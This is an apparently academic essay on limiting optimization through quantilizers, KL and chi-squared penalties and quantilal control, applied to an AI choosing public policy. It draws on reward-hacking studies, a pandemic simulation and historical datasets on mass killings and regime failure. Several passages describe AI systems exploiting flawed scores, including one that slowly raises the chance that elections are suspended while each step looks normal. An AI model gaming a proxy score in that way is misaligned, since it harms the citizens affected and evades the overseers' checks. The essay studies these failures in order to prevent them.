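Developers of language models usually restrain optimization in another way. They train the model to earn a high score but penalize it for its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. For a decision rule that chooses action a with probability P(a), this is:

D(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/γ(a))

KL divergence is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A quantilizer whose cut-off falls between two options has a divergence of exactly log₂(1/q), because it multiplies the probability of every option it keeps by 1/q. But KL divergence is an average, so a rule can stay within a KL limit while multiplying a few probabilities by very large factors, as long as it seldom chooses those options.

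In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that if scores have a heavy tail under the base distribution, then for any average score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some rule reaches that score within that limit. To build such a rule, they take a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, and the KL divergence from the base distribution shrinks towards zero as t grows.

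Suppose the probability that a programme scores above t is 1/t³. A score above 1,000 then has a base probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1 per cent adds at least 10 points to the average, with a divergence from the base distribution of about 0.2 bits. A score above a million has a base probability of one in a billion billion. Raising that to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but with a divergence of only 0.0004 bits. If such scores come from errors, such as invented harvest figures, the extra points do not reflect better policy.

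A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise a one-in-a-billion probability to at most one in a hundred million. Its expected hidden cost stays within the cost bound however heavy the tail is, if the expected cost under the base distribution is finite.

Its gain has no such protection. Kwa and colleagues also studied a rule that, like a quantilizer, keeps only options scoring above a threshold, and they raised the threshold without limit. They assumed that the score is the true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, error produces almost all the extreme scores, so the expected true value falls back to the base average, which the AI could have achieved by imitation. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps growing.

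These results depend on the errors being unrelated to true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is often false in practice. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if errors vary most among the worst options, strong selection can do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. Errors could easily follow this pattern among governments, since those that do the most harm often have the most reason to falsify their statistics.

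It is unclear how often scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are learned scores for a language model's answers, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. If a language model produced the best text they found 1 per cent of the time, its average score would rise by only 0.026, at a divergence of about 19 bits. They warn that future scores may be different, because heavy tails are common in the world, for example in deaths from wars and famines.

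Some limits are stricter than a limit on KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergences, which put more weight on large probability ratios as their order increases. An order close to 1 gives KL divergence, and an infinite order gives the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps at log(1/q). For a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, they prove that a limit of any order above 1 keeps the average score bounded. The best rule under such a limit discards options below a cut-off score and weights the rest by a power of how far their scores exceed it. As the order increases, the weights even out and the rule becomes a quantilizer.

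Zhang and colleagues artificially gave the training score a heavier tail. In small language models, the training score then agreed more closely with a stronger, independent score after training under higher-order limits than under KL. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found something similar for the chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to order 2. Using this divergence often led to higher true performance than using KL, and the results depended less on how strongly the researchers applied it. These findings are encouraging for quantilizers, although none of the experiments tested one.

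### How accurate the score has to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how keeping only the top-scoring fraction of options affects true value. For errors with a thick tail, they suggest keeping a fraction no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value across the base distribution. A correlation of 0.9 would be excellent for a social statistic, but under this rule it still means keeping at least about half the options. With a correlation of 0.99 the minimum is 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

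Selection can be much stronger if the errors are normally distributed. At a correlation of 0.99, the estimate allows q to fall to about two in a hundred billion. The shape of the error distribution therefore matters far more than the correlation. It is also much harder to measure, because it depends on rare cases.

The rule of thumb comes from a simple model in which true value has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. In this model, selecting more strongly than the rule allows loses some of the gain, and the result falls back towards the base average but not below it. If true value has a thicker tail than the errors, strong selection still works. In the worst case, where the errors have the thickest tails among the worst options, expected true value can fall without limit as q approaches zero.

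El-Mhamdi and Hoang are most concerned about systems that change their own environment. They simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user, and scored it with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. Although the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, the highest-scoring of 100,000 versions had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They present this as an illustration, not as strong evidence about real systems. But public policy also changes the people it is meant to serve, so a score based on their earlier behavior may be wrong in a similar way.

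### Finding where selection starts to do harm

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hacking threshold for methods such as best-of-N as the strength of selection beyond which the proxy score keeps rising but true performance falls. The paper describes four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: true performance can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout.

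Their further claim that performance can change direction at most once, which would make the threshold easy to find, is too strong in general. Gui and colleagues prove that performance under best-of-N can change direction as many times as true value does going up the ranking by score, but no more. A single peak is guaranteed only if true value rises and then falls along the ranking. Otherwise, a search that stops at the first decline may miss a better setting.

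Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of options for which both the proxy score and the true value are known. In one test, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5 per cent. When well tuned, the softer, partly random rule that Khattar and colleagues tried on robots achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was to sample from the base model without selection.

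Gui and colleagues later looked for warning signs in the top scores. They used half of the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to check that it helped. In six of 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, all in computer programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. For these six, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with best-of-32. One reward model did best at N = 2 and had lost almost six points by N = 32.

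Other methods need only the scores. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the shape of the score's upper tail for each question, then select strongly if the tail is light and cautiously if it is heavy. In their tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, their method outperformed methods with a fixed strategy. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a warning sign from the scores, intended for cases where right and wrong answers form separate groups of scores. But when Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit would help, their predictions were worse than chance, whereas a measure based on known correct answers was almost perfect.

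The difference matters for a society because scores are easy to produce, while true outcomes may take decades to appear. Gui and colleagues also prove that a sample of n cases cannot show that selecting more strongly than one in n is safe. With 1,000 past programmes whose full effects were known, an analyst would have no evidence that any q below about 0.001 is safe, but a very rare programme would need a q of one in a million.

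A government would also face political pressure to keep lowering q. Each small reduction would tend to raise the score visibly and slightly increase a risk that nobody can see, so the government could pass the threshold long before the harm became apparent.

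## Single laws, whole programmes and long sequences of decisions

The bound on expected harm covers one draw from the base distribution, but a government makes thousands of decisions, and their effects build on each other. A quantilizer that makes twenty moderately selective choices in a row can produce a combination that is almost impossible under the base distribution. The protection a given q provides therefore depends on what counts as one action.

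### What counts as one action

The mathematics works for any list of options, so an action could be a law, an annual budget, a ten-year programme or a constitution. Smaller units have more precedents. In a century, a country that passes 50 laws a year will have passed 5,000 laws, but only 100 budgets, ten of the longer programmes and perhaps two constitutions. An analyst can therefore estimate how often laws go wrong much better than how often constitutions do.

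Treating several laws or decisions as one action captures harm that appears only in combination. A law that lets ministers rule by decree in an emergency may do little damage while independent courts can end the emergency. A law that lets ministers replace judges may do little damage while ministers need parliament's consent for everything else. A country that passes both could lose its courts and its parliament within a year. If each law is a separate action, nobody can state its hidden harm, because that harm depends on which other laws are in force.

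### How selection compounds

Suppose a quantilizer chooses n laws one after another. At each step, it can multiply the probability of a law by at most 1/q, compared with what the base distribution gives that law after the same earlier laws. Multiplying the steps together gives a limit for the whole sequence:

Q(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ γ(a₁, …, aₙ)/qⁿ

With twenty laws and q = 0.1, the limit is a 10²⁰-fold increase. To limit the whole sequence to a tenfold increase, q would have to be about 0.89 at every step.

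| Number of decisions | Largest increase for a sequence at q = 0.5 | Largest increase at q = 0.1 | q per decision that holds the sequence to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | 0.63 |
| 20 | about a million | 10²⁰ | 0.89 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.98 |

A tenfold limit allows 3.3 bits of selection, which is a sixth of a bit for each of twenty laws. That corresponds to a quantilizer with q = 0.89 for each law, which discards only the lowest-scoring 11 per cent of options and so differs little from an imitator.

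A sequence comes close to the limit when the score favours the same kind of change at every decision. Suppose six laws would together prevent any court, parliament or statistics office from checking the government. The base distribution gives each law a probability of 10 per cent, whatever came before, so the full set has a probability of one in a million. If each law ranks highest among its alternatives, perhaps because it speeds up decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is certain to adopt all six. With q = 0.5, the full set is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Someone who compared each law on its own with past legislation would find nothing unusual.

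If hidden harms add up and the harm from each decision is independent of the others, the factor of 1/q does not compound, and the expected total harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's total, however many decisions there are. Taylor analysed this case as a series of independent games. Without such an assumption, MIRI notes, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Road repairs in separate districts might fit the assumption fairly well, but laws about courts, elections and official statistics do not, because each one changes how much damage the others can do.

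A society could also limit total selection by requiring that the q values of all its decisions multiply to at least 0.1. It could then use q = 0.1 for one decision and imitate for the other nineteen, or use q = 0.32 for two and imitate for the rest. This would let it save selection for the questions on which it trusts the score most. But once it reached the limit, every later decision would have to be pure imitation unless someone reset the limit. Resetting it every decade would let the compounding resume, though more slowly.

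### Drawing a whole programme at once

The six laws are much less dangerous if the quantilizer treats all the laws of a decade as one programme and draws once. At q = 0.1, their combined probability can then rise from one in a million to at most one in 100,000. This tenfold limit applies to the programme as a whole, which is very unusual even though its parts are not.

A single draw also gives up most of the gain in score. Suppose a programme's score is the sum of the scores of its twenty laws, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table compares three ways of choosing the programme.

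| Method | Largest increase for any programme | Expected gain in score over imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate draws at q = 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 35.1 |
| Twenty separate draws at q = 0.89 | 10 | 4.2 |
| One draw of the whole programme at q = 0.1 | 10 | 7.8 |

Under the same tenfold limit, one draw of the whole programme gains nearly twice as much as twenty lenient draws. It still gains less than a quarter as much as twenty selective draws would. A society that wants the guarantee must give up most of the improvement the score could bring.

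Whole programmes also have fewer precedents than single laws. A hundred countries with a century of records would supply 500,000 laws at the rate above but only 1,000 ten-year programmes, many of them copied from neighbouring countries. The cost bound depends on an estimate of how often programmes end in catastrophe, and that estimate would be based on a much smaller sample.

Longer commitments also make correction slower. If a ten-year food programme causes a famine in its second year, the government has to continue the programme or break its commitment, and breaking it means making another draw. A programme could include rules for handling problems, such as releasing stored grain when market prices double, but these rules help only with problems that someone foresaw.

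*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of the harm slower decisions can do in an epidemic. The study simulated a town of 1,000 people with hospital places for ten critically ill patients. An AI acting as the government could raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, on a scale from 0 to 4, over 120 simulated days. It received only imperfect test results and the number of people in hospital. Its score penalized overfull hospitals, strict restrictions and, slightly, frequent changes of level.

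The trained AI did better on every measure than the best hand-written plan, which moved to the strictest level after ten infections, held it for 30 days and then relaxed it one level every ten days. Unlike the plan, the AI could react to new cases, but it had also had about a million training steps to find a good strategy. When Kompella and colleagues let it act only once a week instead of daily, its score fell slightly. At q = 0.1, that change would greatly limit compounding, reducing the largest possible increase for a sequence from 10¹²⁰ to about 10¹⁷. However, an epidemic in a small town gives quick feedback, and it takes much longer than a week to discover that a school reform has failed.

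The compounding continues even when the AI chooses whole programmes. Five successive ten-year programmes, each drawn with q = 0.1, can make a fifty-year course of events 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. The problem is worse if the base distribution for each new programme comes from the society that earlier programmes have changed, because the AI's own actions then shift the reference point.

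### Quantilal control

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed quantilal control, an extension of quantilization that limits the conditions a society ends up in instead of the sequence of decisions that leads there. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states. Each state has a score, and the AI's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state.

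Each state also has a hidden penalty, which is never negative. The total hidden cost is the sum of the penalties of all the states the world passes through, with later penalties counting for less. The model's version of the cost-independence assumption is that harm at any moment depends on the present state, not on how the world got there, and that harms at different moments add up.

For any decision rule, let Z(s) be the share of time the world spends in state s, with later periods again counting for less. Researchers call this distribution an occupancy measure. Z₀(s) is the corresponding share under the base rule, the decision rule that people already trust. Suppose the base rule's average hidden penalty is at most η, in the same units as the score. In the worst case, all of that penalty lies in the state whose share the AI has increased most. The AI's guaranteed performance is therefore:

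average score − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s))

Kosoy's decision rule maximizes this quantity, which has the same form as the guarantee for a single draw (the expected score minus k/q), but with the largest ratio of time shares in place of 1/q. The number of decisions does not appear in it. If the base rule depends only on the current state, the best achievable guarantee approaches a finite limit as the distant future comes to count as much as the present. The guarantee never has to fall below the lowest score minus η, because the AI can always follow the base rule.

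For example, suppose a country under the base rule spends 1 per cent of its time with courts that the government controls. Reported output scores 30 in those periods and 10 in the others. Each additional percentage point of time with controlled courts raises the average score by 0.2 and the ratio by 1, so it raises the worst-case hidden harm by η. If η is above 0.2, the AI keeps the share at 1 per cent. If η is below 0.2, it raises the share as far as it can, up to 100 per cent. So a small error about hidden harm can lead to a very different decision, as with the choice of q for a single draw.

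*Computing an exact quantilal policy* proves that an algorithm can find such a decision rule in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the AI discounts later periods at a constant rate, it needs to know only the current state to choose its action. It may have to choose at random, whereas an ordinary maximizer in the same model never needs to.

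Two assumptions are harder to meet for a society. The AI has to know how every action changes the probabilities of every future state, and someone has to decide what a state includes. If a state describes only present conditions, such as output, health and the independence of the courts, it leaves out harm that depends on history, such as the harm from a treaty the government broke ten years ago. Adding history to the description corrects this, but if each state records everything that ever happened, only one sequence of events leads to each state. The ratio of time shares then becomes the ratio for whole sequences, which compounds fully again.

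### Similar actions, different outcomes

A more common way to restrain an AI over many steps is to penalize it for acting differently from the base rule in each situation. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan explain in *Correlated Proxies* why this can fail. In one of their simulations, an AI gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its score puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each step, the AI gives slightly less insulin than the base rule would. Each dose looks normal, but over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

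A small change matters most when a step is hard to reverse. Suppose the base rule gives a 1 per cent chance each year that a government suspends elections for good, and an AI raises the chance to 2 per cent. The AI's behaviour in any single year is almost indistinguishable from the base rule's, with a KL divergence of about 0.006 bits. After fifty years, the probability that elections have been suspended is 64 per cent instead of 39 per cent.

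Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. They consider penalties based on a broad family of divergences between actions, including KL and chi-squared. For every such penalty, however it is scaled, there is an environment in which an AI can improve its penalized score while doing worse than the base rule on the true goal. In their proof's example, which works like the one about elections, the AI doubles a small probability of leaving one state for a worse one.

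Comparing occupancy measures avoids the problem, because the extra years without elections show up directly. Let r be the correlation between the score and true value across the states and actions that the base rule produces. Let G be the AI's gain in average score over the base rule, in standard deviations, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true value, also in standard deviations, is at least:

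(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With χ² = 1, the score has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations when r = 0.9, or 0.87 when r = 0.5, before the formula guarantees any true improvement. The guarantee applies only if the AI never enters a state or takes an action there that the base rule would not. In some environments the guaranteed improvement never rises above zero, even though a better decision rule exists.

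The same formula applies to a quantilizer that draws a whole programme at once. At q = 0.1, χ² is 9, and if scores are normally distributed, the guarantee is positive only when r is above about 0.81.

### A simulated pandemic

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes the experiment closest to public policy. It tests faulty scores in a simulated town built by Kompella and colleagues. The AI's score covered public and economic health but left out politics. Larger models kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions much sooner than smaller models did. A lockdown that begins before most people see a threat may be good for health and still make a government lose its support.

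Laidlaw and colleagues used this setting to compare different ways of keeping an AI close to a base rule. Their true goal included everything in the score plus the political cost, weighted the same as infections. They made the base rule by training a network to copy a mixture of hand-written plans and government strategies from Kompella's study. The study's three hand-written plans differed only in how fast they reopened, and its government strategies approximated what Sweden and Italy did. The Swedish one used only two levels of restriction. The base rule therefore imitated only a simplified version of what real governments did, and nothing in it reflected how officials or parliaments reach decisions.

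The table gives each method's result on the true goal, where values closer to zero are better. Each result is the median of five training runs. For methods with a penalty, the result is for the penalty strength that worked best.

| Method | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base rule | −12.26 |
| Maximizing the score with no restraint | −29.57 |
| Keeping actions close to the base rule (KL) | −12.20 |
| Keeping actions close (chi-squared) | −12.29 |
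| Keeping states and actions together close (KL) | −11.73 |
| Keeping states and actions together close (chi-squared) | −11.17 |
| Keeping states close (chi-squared) | −10.68 |
| Keeping states close (KL) | −10.24 |
| Training on the true goal | −2.65 |

Without restraint, the AI did far worse than the simple plans it could have copied. Keeping its actions close to the base rule prevented the damage but brought no real improvement over imitation. Keeping the states close to those under the base rule closed about a fifth of the gap between the base rule and an AI that knew the true goal. The rest of the gap remained because the AI had to stay near a mediocre base rule and had only an incomplete score to guide it.

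These results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. With the KL penalty on states, doubling the strength from 0.006 to 0.012 changed the median from −58.08 to −10.60. The chi-squared penalty on states was much less sensitive to strength, with medians between −10.68 and −11.25 across a fiftyfold range. Even so, the results at one of those strengths had a standard deviation of about 10, so at least one of the five runs must have gone very badly, which matters because a society would get only one run.

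Choosing the best strength also required knowing the true reward, which Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out is infeasible in practice in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They trained an AI to do well under the worst true goal that has a given correlation with the score. In the same pandemic simulation and several others, this improved worst-case results, and performance on the actual true goal stayed competitive.

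Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible true goals at each of several levels of correlation and compared average results in simulations of the pandemic and of traffic. The base rule came last at every level, partly because every goal correlated with the score that the other systems had trained on. The result still illustrates that a base rule can be both safe and a poor guide to what people want.

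These methods are forms of regularization, not quantilization. The AI maximizes its score minus a penalty for departing from the base rule. The KL and chi-squared penalties depend on averages, so they have the weakness of any limit on average divergence, whereas quantilal control penalizes the largest ratio of time shares. The experiment supports the general idea of limiting states instead of actions, but nobody has tested a quantilizer in this simulation.

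The simulated government also has far less power than a real one. It can change only one setting, which has five levels, and cannot alter the courts, the press or the way the town counts its sick. Political cost is a term in a formula, and there are no voters who might remove the government. Kompella and colleagues matched the simulator to real data in only one respect, the roughly 30 days that deaths in Sweden took to peak. They warn that its many adjustable parameters can dramatically change its behaviour, and that it must be fitted to a particular community before anyone uses it for real decisions there.

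It is also hard to measure how much more often the AI reaches a state than the base rule does. To estimate this, both research groups trained a second network to distinguish the AI's states from the base rule's. Liu and colleagues found that the original experiments had trained this network too little, and that in some of the other simulations the AI still entered states that the base rule never visited. They detected no such states in the pandemic simulation, but acknowledge that the network may have missed rare events, which matter most for a society.

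More data improves the estimate only slowly. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of observations, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. Researchers can run the base rule in a simulator as often as they like, but historical data is limited to the governments that existed.

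## Drawing on the record of past institutions

A base distribution drawn from history gives each programme a probability based on how often societies have adopted it. Someone must first decide which societies to include, which programmes are alike, and how much weight to give each case. These decisions largely determine which programmes count as normal for a quantilizer.

### From records to probabilities

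Suppose researchers divide every society's history into ten-year periods and describe the policies in force during each one. They sort these cases into types, such as "free trade in grain with public stores", and give each case i a weight w(i). The base probability of a type is its share of the total weight:

γ(a) = (sum of w(i) over cases of type a) / (sum of w(i) over all cases)

Splitting a type into ten variants does not raise its total probability, as it would under a uniform distribution, because the variants divide the same cases among them.

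Several datasets could supply the cases. Seshat: Global History Databank covers independent political units, or polities, from villages to empires, between roughly 10,000 BCE and 1900. *The Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a checked subset with 374 polities and 136 variables, and Seshat's *Data* page lists a newer release, Polaris-2026. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg rates more than 600 attributes of government in 202 countries and territories since 1789. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force. The Political Instability Task Force lists civil wars, collapses of government and mass killings since 1955.

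These datasets mostly describe institutions and events. To build a record of programmes with known results, researchers would have to code grain policies, tax systems and vaccination campaigns from written histories. They would also have to decide whether to record what the law said or what governments did. Elkins and colleagues found that only 33 per cent of self-described constitutions in force specify how legislators are selected, so a distribution built from constitutional texts would miss much of how governments work.

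### How the weights change what is typical

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the V-Dem data and counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies make up 51 per cent of the distribution if every country counts equally. Weighting countries by population raises that share to 74 per cent, partly because V-Dem classes India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan as autocracies.

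Suppose the score rewards quick decisions, so that every autocratic programme ranks above every democratic one. A quantilizer with q = 0.74 would then pick an autocratic programme every time with population weights, but a democratic one in about three draws out of ten with equal weights.

Trends also depend on how countries are weighted. Nord and colleagues find that the average country was as democratic in 2025 as in 1995, but that the average person's level of democracy was back to that of 1978. When countries are weighted by territory, the 2025 average is back to its 1989 level, and when they are weighted by economic output, it is at its lowest in more than 50 years.

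Constitutions show how much the unit of counting matters. The Dominican Republic has written 29 since 1844, while the United States has kept one since 1789. Dominican practice has 29 times the weight of American practice if each document counts once, but only about three-quarters if each year does. Elkins and colleagues note that Hispaniola, the island the Dominican Republic shares with Haiti, has produced 7 per cent of all the constitutions in their data.

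Weighting a long record by population makes recent years count for much more than early ones. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) puts the world's population at about 195 million in the year 60 and 7.2 billion in 2015, so one recent year would count as much as about 37 years of the first century.

Weighting by population seems to best suit an AI that acts for everyone, since it reflects how people have usually lived. But it also gives most of the weight to a few large states, whose practices may owe a lot to one ruling party or one war. Weighting by survival favours institutions that last, on the theory that people replace the ones that fail them. This theory is shaky, because an institution can also last when nobody is able to remove it. Chile's 1980 constitution, which Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship commissioned, outlived the dictatorship,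 and the Dominican Republic stayed authoritarian through nearly all its constitutions.

### The case for history

Governments ran the programmes in the historical record under real conditions, with actual harvests, smugglers and officials. Historians can often establish who went hungry, even if the government of the day measured only output. Applying the cost bound requires an estimate of the expected hidden cost under γ, and the historical record offers more direct evidence about it than any other source. A programme that an imitator has just written comes with no such evidence. Anyone who doubts a historical case can also look it up and dispute it.

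There is some evidence that patterns in the record persist. The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, fits a statistical model to data on mass killings since 1960. Its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) reports that, in tests on later years not used to fit the model, about two-thirds of the countries with a new mass killing were among the 30 ranked highest. The ranking covers 168 countries, so the top 30 make up 18 per cent of it.

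However, predicting an outcome is easier than finding a policy that changes it. In the same model, countries that have not accepted a certain human rights protocol are at higher risk, but the project warns that persuading them to ratify it might not prevent any killing. An AI that copied the visible features of peaceful countries could make the same mistake on a large scale. The record shows which policies and outcomes occurred together, but finding out which policies caused which outcomes takes further work.

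### Survivors and gaps

Turchin and colleagues include a polity only if it existed at a century mark, such as 300 or 400 CE. This suits their research on slow changes in social complexity, where shorter intervals would mostly repeat the same data. But the same rule would badly distort an estimate of how often polities fail. If founding dates are random, a polity that lasts 20 years has a one-in-five chance of entering the sample, while one that lasts a century is certain to enter. Suppose half of all polities collapse after 20 years and the other half last exactly a century. The short-lived half would then make up only a sixth of the sample.

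Other gaps reflect who held power. In regions where centralized states developed late, Seshat's data often start only when European explorers arrived. Cirillo and Taleb's data include no wars among the peoples of the Americas before European contact. The Early Warning Project cautions that its data may not fully reflect conditions where governments restrict access, citing North Korea and China's Xinjiang region among its examples. Governments with the most to hide therefore tend to look better in such data than they are.

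Estimates of past harm can also be too high. Historians have put the death toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million, based partly on a drop in the tax census. Cirillo and Taleb point out that the rebellion may also have reduced the number of census takers, and that the true toll could be a tenth of that estimate.

Historical records are more likely to omit small reforms than upheavals. The Comparative Constitutions Project, which maintains the constitutional data, is confident that it has found nearly all new constitutions but is less certain about amendments. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, against 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement. Any amendments missing from the data are therefore small changes, and a distribution that leaves them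 out makes drastic change look more normal than it was.

### Copying between states

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton objected that the societies in a comparative study of marriage customs were not independent cases, because societies copy one another. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. If an empire imposes a land tax on 40 provinces that later become states, the record contains 40 land taxes that all came from one decision.

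When institutions copy one another, their record provides less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. If cases come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n cases are worth about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 1,000 programmes in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the record provides as much evidence about the average as about 182 independent programmes would.

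Seshat's founders chose their first regions to keep historical links between cultures to a minimum, but according to Seshat's *How we work*, the databank has since expanded into adjoining regions. The expansion improves coverage but makes the cases less independent. One remedy is to give a group of copied policies the combined weight of a single case. However, governments sometimes copy a policy after seeing that it works, as many did with smallpox vaccination, and treating all those adoptions as one case would discard evidence in the policy's favour.

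### When harm was the normal practice

MIRI's argument for quantilizers relies on harmful plans being rare among human actions, but harmful policies were common among past states. Slavery was legal in many of the largest states through most of recorded history, and the last country to abolish it, Mauritania, did so in 1981. New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections in 1893, seven years before Seshat's nearly 12,000-year range ends. War between states was also routine. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) counts 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, about one every two years.

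Selection cannot fix this. If 30 per cent of the programmes in the distribution use forced labour, and forced labour raises measured output, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 or less will choose one of them every time. Programmes that give women the vote would be so improbable that finding one would take very strong selection, and the score used to select probably doesn't measure whether women can vote.

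The frequency of a policy in the past may not be evidence of its safety at all. Enslaved people, conquered people and women had little or no say in which policies governments adopted. A practice could remain common for centuries because the people it harmed could not end it, so its frequency reflects who held power more than how much harm it did. Starting the record in 1945 would remove many of these cases, but it would leave less than a century of evidence about rare disasters.

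### Histories that nobody could observe

No historical dataset contains a programme that killed everyone. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this gap the anthropic shadow and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of events that could end humanity.

Suppose each period has a probability p of a disaster, and a civilization survives each disaster with probability s. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.1, a civilization that is still alive will typically find disasters in only one out of every 11 past periods, because ps/(1 − p + ps) = 0.05/0.55. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate in its historical record. If this reasoning is right, an analyst should raise any estimate of catastrophic risk based on that record.

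The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the correction. As Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out, the analyst knows the record and wants to infer p, whereas the calculation starts from p and predicts the record. If k disasters struck in n periods and none was fatal, the probability of that history is proportional to:

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × sᵏ

The factor sᵏ is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect how those values compare. The best-supported value of p is still k/n, the observed rate. Long survival is evidence that disasters are rare, and this offsets the correction exactly.

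Thomas compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns almost nothing from the fact that none of them died young. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Seshat's century marks resemble the first study because they select polities by how long they lasted. Thomas thinks human survival is closer to the second, because nobody picked the Earth from many planets after seeing which ones survived.

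The argument depends on the premise that people should use ordinary chances even when an event affects how many observers will ever exist. Thomas expects others to dispute this premise, which conflicts with some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world. Thomas still seems to have the better case, since the alternative would make the odds of a coin toss depend on how many people would be born after heads.

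Even without an anthropic shadow, survival is weak evidence about recent dangers. If an event has not happened in n years, annual rates up to about 3/n are compatible with the record at the 95 per cent confidence level. For the roughly 200,000 years of the human species, that limit is about one in 67,000 a year. For the 81 years since governments acquired nuclear weapons, it is 3.7 per cent a year. So the record cannot show that programmes involving such weapons are safe, and it contains no cases of government by a superintelligence.

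### A failure rate for governments

Smaller catastrophes leave witnesses, so analysts can count them. The Early Warning Project defines a mass killing as one in which armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group. About 1.4 per cent of countries have a new one in any given year. If the risk is the same every year, a country's chance of at least one during a ten-year programme is 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13 per cent.

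*State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019) lists 45 genocides and politicides (mass murders of political opponents) from 1955 to 2018, and 136 adverse regime changes, such as the collapse of state authority or of democratic institutions. It counts 171 cases after including civil wars and merging failures that overlap or follow within five years. If there were 150 countries on average, these 64 years contain 9,600 country-years. The table converts the counts into ten-year rates and applies the factor of 1/q.

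| Type of failure | Rate per year | Chance in ten years | Bound at q = 0.5 | Bound at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide or politicide | 0.5% | 5% | 9% | 46% |
| New mass killing | 1.4% | 13% | 26% | no limit |
| Adverse regime change | 1.4% | 13% | 27% | no limit |
| Any of the task force's failures | 1.8% | 16% | 33% | no limit |

These shares are far above the catastrophic share of 0.2 per cent used earlier to illustrate the bound. Even a society that accepted a 10 per cent chance of genocide could not set q below about 0.46. At q = 0.1, the bound gives no protection against a new mass killing.

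The rates are crude, and some of the errors make them too high. Rebels carry out some mass killings, and a killing that would have happened under any programme was not caused by the one in force. Risk is also concentrated in a few countries. Only Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Pakistan had an estimated two-year risk above 10 per cent in the 2024–25 assessment. Repeated killings in the same countries affect fewer country-decades than the formula implies.

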